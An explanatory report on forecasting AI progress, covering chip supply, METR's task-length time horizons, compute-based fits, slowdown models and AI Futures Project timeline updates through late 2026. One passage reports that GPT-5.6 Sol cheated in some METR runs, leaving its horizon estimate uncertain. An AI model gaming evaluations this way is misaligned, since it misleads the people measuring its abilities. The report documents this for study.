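The supply of chips is a limit as well as money, because everyone who uses AI shares the same chips. Dean estimated the world's AI computing power in March 2025 at the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips. At full speed, each does about 10^15 FLOP per second, so together they could do 3 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. That would be enough for about 3 billion of the example's projects at 10^20 FLOP each, but fewer than a million at 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP each.

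GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* draws a similar conclusion about human-level AI. If performance depends on using a lot of compute at run time, the first such systems could be very expensive to run, and a company could run fewer copies at once. An ability might then exist for years before it has much effect on the economy.

But supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6×. At 4.6× a year, capacity would grow from a million projects a year to 3 billion in a little over five years, even if nobody trained a better model.

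## Task length and training compute: METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI fails at it more often than not. This shows more directly than a puzzle score how much of somebody's work an AI could do. Both this task length and training compute have grown exponentially since 2019, and several forecasters have used one to predict the other.

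### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time, where the length is how long a skilled person takes. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
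2. It runs the AI six times on each task, scores the results automatically and checks for cheating.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. It finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% when (*t* / *h*)^*b* equals a quarter. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon if *b* is 1, and a sixteenth if *b* is 0.5.

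A two-hour horizon means that the AI has an even chance of success, on average, on tasks that take a person two hours. The AI itself usually finishes several times faster, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

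METR bases its task times on people who have about five years of relevant experience but don't know the project. It therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

### A trend that has sped up

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or one doubling every 6.8 months.

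Growth has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, and the new version gives a long-run doubling time of 196 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to that release, estimated recent growth at about 10× a year, compared with 3× before 2024.

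| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

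By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is also hard to measure because the model cheated in some runs. The estimate is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust.

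*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably with a 50% success rate, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

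The update also included tasks that require judgment, which METR can't score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it.

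### How much the measurement errors matter

An error in the horizon itself has only a modest effect on a forecast date. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every four months, that shifts a date by up to about six weeks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a date by about five months at the same doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But it could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for.

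Equal proportional increases in human time also aren't equally hard for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models were past this flat stretch by early 2025, so it can't explain why growth has been faster since then, but some of the earlier growth may have been easier than it looked.

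The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons there can be much longer or shorter.

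### Compute instead of the date

A trend over time doesn't tell a forecaster what would happen if companies bought less compute. In 2025, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plotted METR's 50% horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The fitted line was:

task length ∝ C^0.694

Ten times the compute therefore goes with about five times the task length (10^0.694). The fit is loose, with compute accounting for 73% of the variation. A line through four GPT models fits much better and gives a factor of 3.2 instead of five.

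The fit implies a doubling time close to the seven-month trend. If training compute grows 4.5× a year, task length grows by 4.5^0.694, or 2.84×, a year, doubling every eight months. If compute grows 5× a year, Epoch AI's current estimate, task length doubles every 7.4 months.

It would have been hard not to get this agreement, because compute and task length both grew exponentially over the same years. The slope of log task length against log compute is therefore roughly the ratio of their growth rates, and multiplying it by the growth rate of compute just gives back the growth rate of task length. Any other quantity that grew steadily over those years would pass the same test. For example, the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5× a year. By the same reasoning, a tenfold increase in it goes with an 850-fold increase in task length, but nobody would expect cheaper chips alone to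 produce that.

Better methods are the most obvious thing the line leaves out. The post points out that Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. Suppose that task length depends on effective compute, and that physical compute grew 4.5× a year. The same line is then compatible with very different effects of compute alone:

| Assumed algorithmic progress per year | Task length from 10× the compute, same methods |
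|---|---|
| none | 4.9× |
| 3× | 2.5× |
| 10× | 1.9× |

If compute stopped growing, the first row implies that progress would stop, while the second implies that task length would keep doubling about every 19 months as long as methods kept improving 3× a year.

Companies also changed what they spent compute on. A commenter on the post noted that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers trained partly by rewarding correct answers, lie above a line through the older GPT models. Reasoning models use more compute at run time, which training totals don't include.

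### Seven systems with both numbers

More data could help separate these causes, but little of it is public. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from compute and capability records, but ended up auditing the records instead. The sample covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026 and doesn't include every release.

| | Systems | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
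|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

None of the closed models that Costa selected from 2026 has a compute estimate, so a fit of task length to compute can't include any of the models responsible for the recent growth. The seven systems it can include come from a narrow period. Costa also warns against treating the missing estimates as random, because disclosure varies by company and year.

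The cell for open-weight systems is empty partly because Costa used only the 2026 version of METR's measurements. METR's update log shows that it measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Adding them would give more data points, though on an older scale. METR could probably fill the rest of this gap by testing more open-weight models. Only the companies can fill the other gap, through the kind of disclosure Heim asked for in 2021.

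Even with more compute estimates, nearly all the evidence on task length would come from one organisation, METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit. METR's results share tasks and methods, so a fault in either would affect many of them.

### What happens if compute slows down

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take a different approach. They don't try to separate compute from better methods, because in their model compute produces the better methods too. The model has two parts:

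- The horizon depends only on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the multiplier from better methods.
- The yearly growth of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*, where *E* is the compute researchers use for experiments. The *A*^*β* on the bottom means that improvements get harder to find as methods get better.

The result follows in a few steps, with growth measured in logarithms:

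1. The horizon's growth is *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*), where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute.
2. Methods can improve at a steady rate only if *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β* stays constant. That requires *A* to grow *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E*. With compute growing as quickly as it has, methods settle into this pattern within months.
3. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate as the total. The horizon's growth is then:

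horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

If the model is right, *γ* was constant from 2019 to 2025, because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. If *γ* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that come in several sizes, to test whether *γ* is constant. Models within a family are trained with almost the same methods but different amounts of compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmark scores. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude, though the horizon levels off a little for the largest models.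 The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, it would reach them seven years later than the trend implies.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until compute growth halves, and every 14 months after that. A milestone two doublings past the slowdown arrives 14 months late, while one eight doublings past it arrives 56 months late. The predicted delay therefore depends heavily on how long the horizon already is when compute growth slows.

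The predicted delay also depends on compute being the only limit on research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers keep improving AI without more compute. In an appendix, they add human labour to the model and get the same result if the research workforce grows about as fast as compute. But if AI can do much of the research, labour could grow far faster than compute, and the delay would be shorter or might not happen.

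### The compute needed to automate coding

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, uses METR's trend to estimate when an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff, will arrive. Forecasters choose the time horizon such an AI would need. The model extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute corresponds to that horizon, then forecasts when a company will have that much. It allows for slower growth in compute and staff and, like Davidson's model, for AI that speeds up AI research.

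This replaces the comparison with the brain, but the required horizon is still a guess. The forecasters also have to decide whether each doubling will be easier than the last. They argue that the trend must eventually bend upward, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. The assumption matters a great deal. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours, reaching a work year of 2,000 hours takes 8.6 doublings:

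| Time taken by successive doublings | Time to reach a work year |
|---|---|
| 4 months, then 10% less each time | 24 months |
| 4 months every time | 35 months |
| 4 months, then 10% more each time | 51 months |

In the first row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder from the model. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and a possible shortage of data, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of a date after 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

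By April, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter doubling time saves 15 months over ten doublings, and the lower requirement saves about six months.

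In August the group started to rely less on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the compute requirement. The one they prefer extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and the other extrapolates AI revenue.

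The most recent forecasts give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said on 10 November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder, because a company with such an AI would rather work without its human researchers than without the AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

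The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The runs of their model that match this figure give a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these project researchers' productivity or the share of work that AI has taken over, and none projects task length.

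The evidence behind the estimate is hard for outsiders to judge. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### The extrapolations against 2026

Progress was much faster than the seven-month trend predicted. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in early 2025, three more doublings would have brought the time horizon to 6.7 hours by November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week, taken as 40 hours, is six times that. On the old trend, AI would not have reached 40 hours until about May 2028.

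Forecasters who had seen newer results did better. Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. She extended the old trend from Opus 4.5, which gave roughly 20 hours, and added a little in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later she already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

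| Extrapolation | Prediction | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend, from early 2025 | 6.7 hours | about 40 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of the year | about 40 hours |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | 10× a year, slowing in 2026 or 2027 | about 10× a year, no slowdown yet |
| Line fitted to training compute, 2025 | at least 4 × 10^28 FLOP for 40-hour tasks | largest known run 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
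| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | one-month tasks in 2029, or 2033 if compute slows | mid-2027 at the current rate |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | under 4% chance of 1.7-fold acceleration by now | 1.7-fold, from METR's estimates |

The compute fit probably did badly too. It puts tasks of two and a half months at 10^31 FLOP. Following the line back from there gives the requirement in the table, which is about 80 times the compute used for Grok 4. OpenAI may have used more compute for GPT-6 Astra than xAI used for Grok 4, but 80 times as much seems unlikely. Better methods, longer reasoning and training that rewards correct answers probably account for much of the improvement over Grok 4.

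The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues predicted hasn't been tested, because they didn't expect it until about 2028. But the recent acceleration is hard to explain with their model. If the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, cutting the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 would have required compute to grow about 23× a year instead of 5×. Epoch AI's figures show no sign of such growth. For the model to hold, either *γ* must have changed or something besides compute must have sped up research.

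Part of the acceleration comes from changes in the test. Costa compared seven systems on both the 2025 and 2026 versions and found that each doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A seven-month doubling time on the old version would therefore be about 5.8 months on the new one for the same models. Most of the acceleration remains unexplained, and METR has since changed the tasks again.

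The AI Futures Model underestimated how fast AI's contribution to research would grow, whereas the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of progress on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. In November, however, they estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

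A forecast can also be accurate for benchmark horizons but not for real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published on tasks from inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR horizons estimated from the same models' general benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. That gap is a little over five doublings, or a lag of about a year and a half at the current rate. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which would mean the lag is getting longer.

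Some of this gap may come from the tasks. If a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible, no AI can reach 80% reliability at any length. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, is far ahead. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. AI will probably be able to do a month of ordinary office work later than the benchmark trend predicts, but there isn't yet enough data to say how much later.
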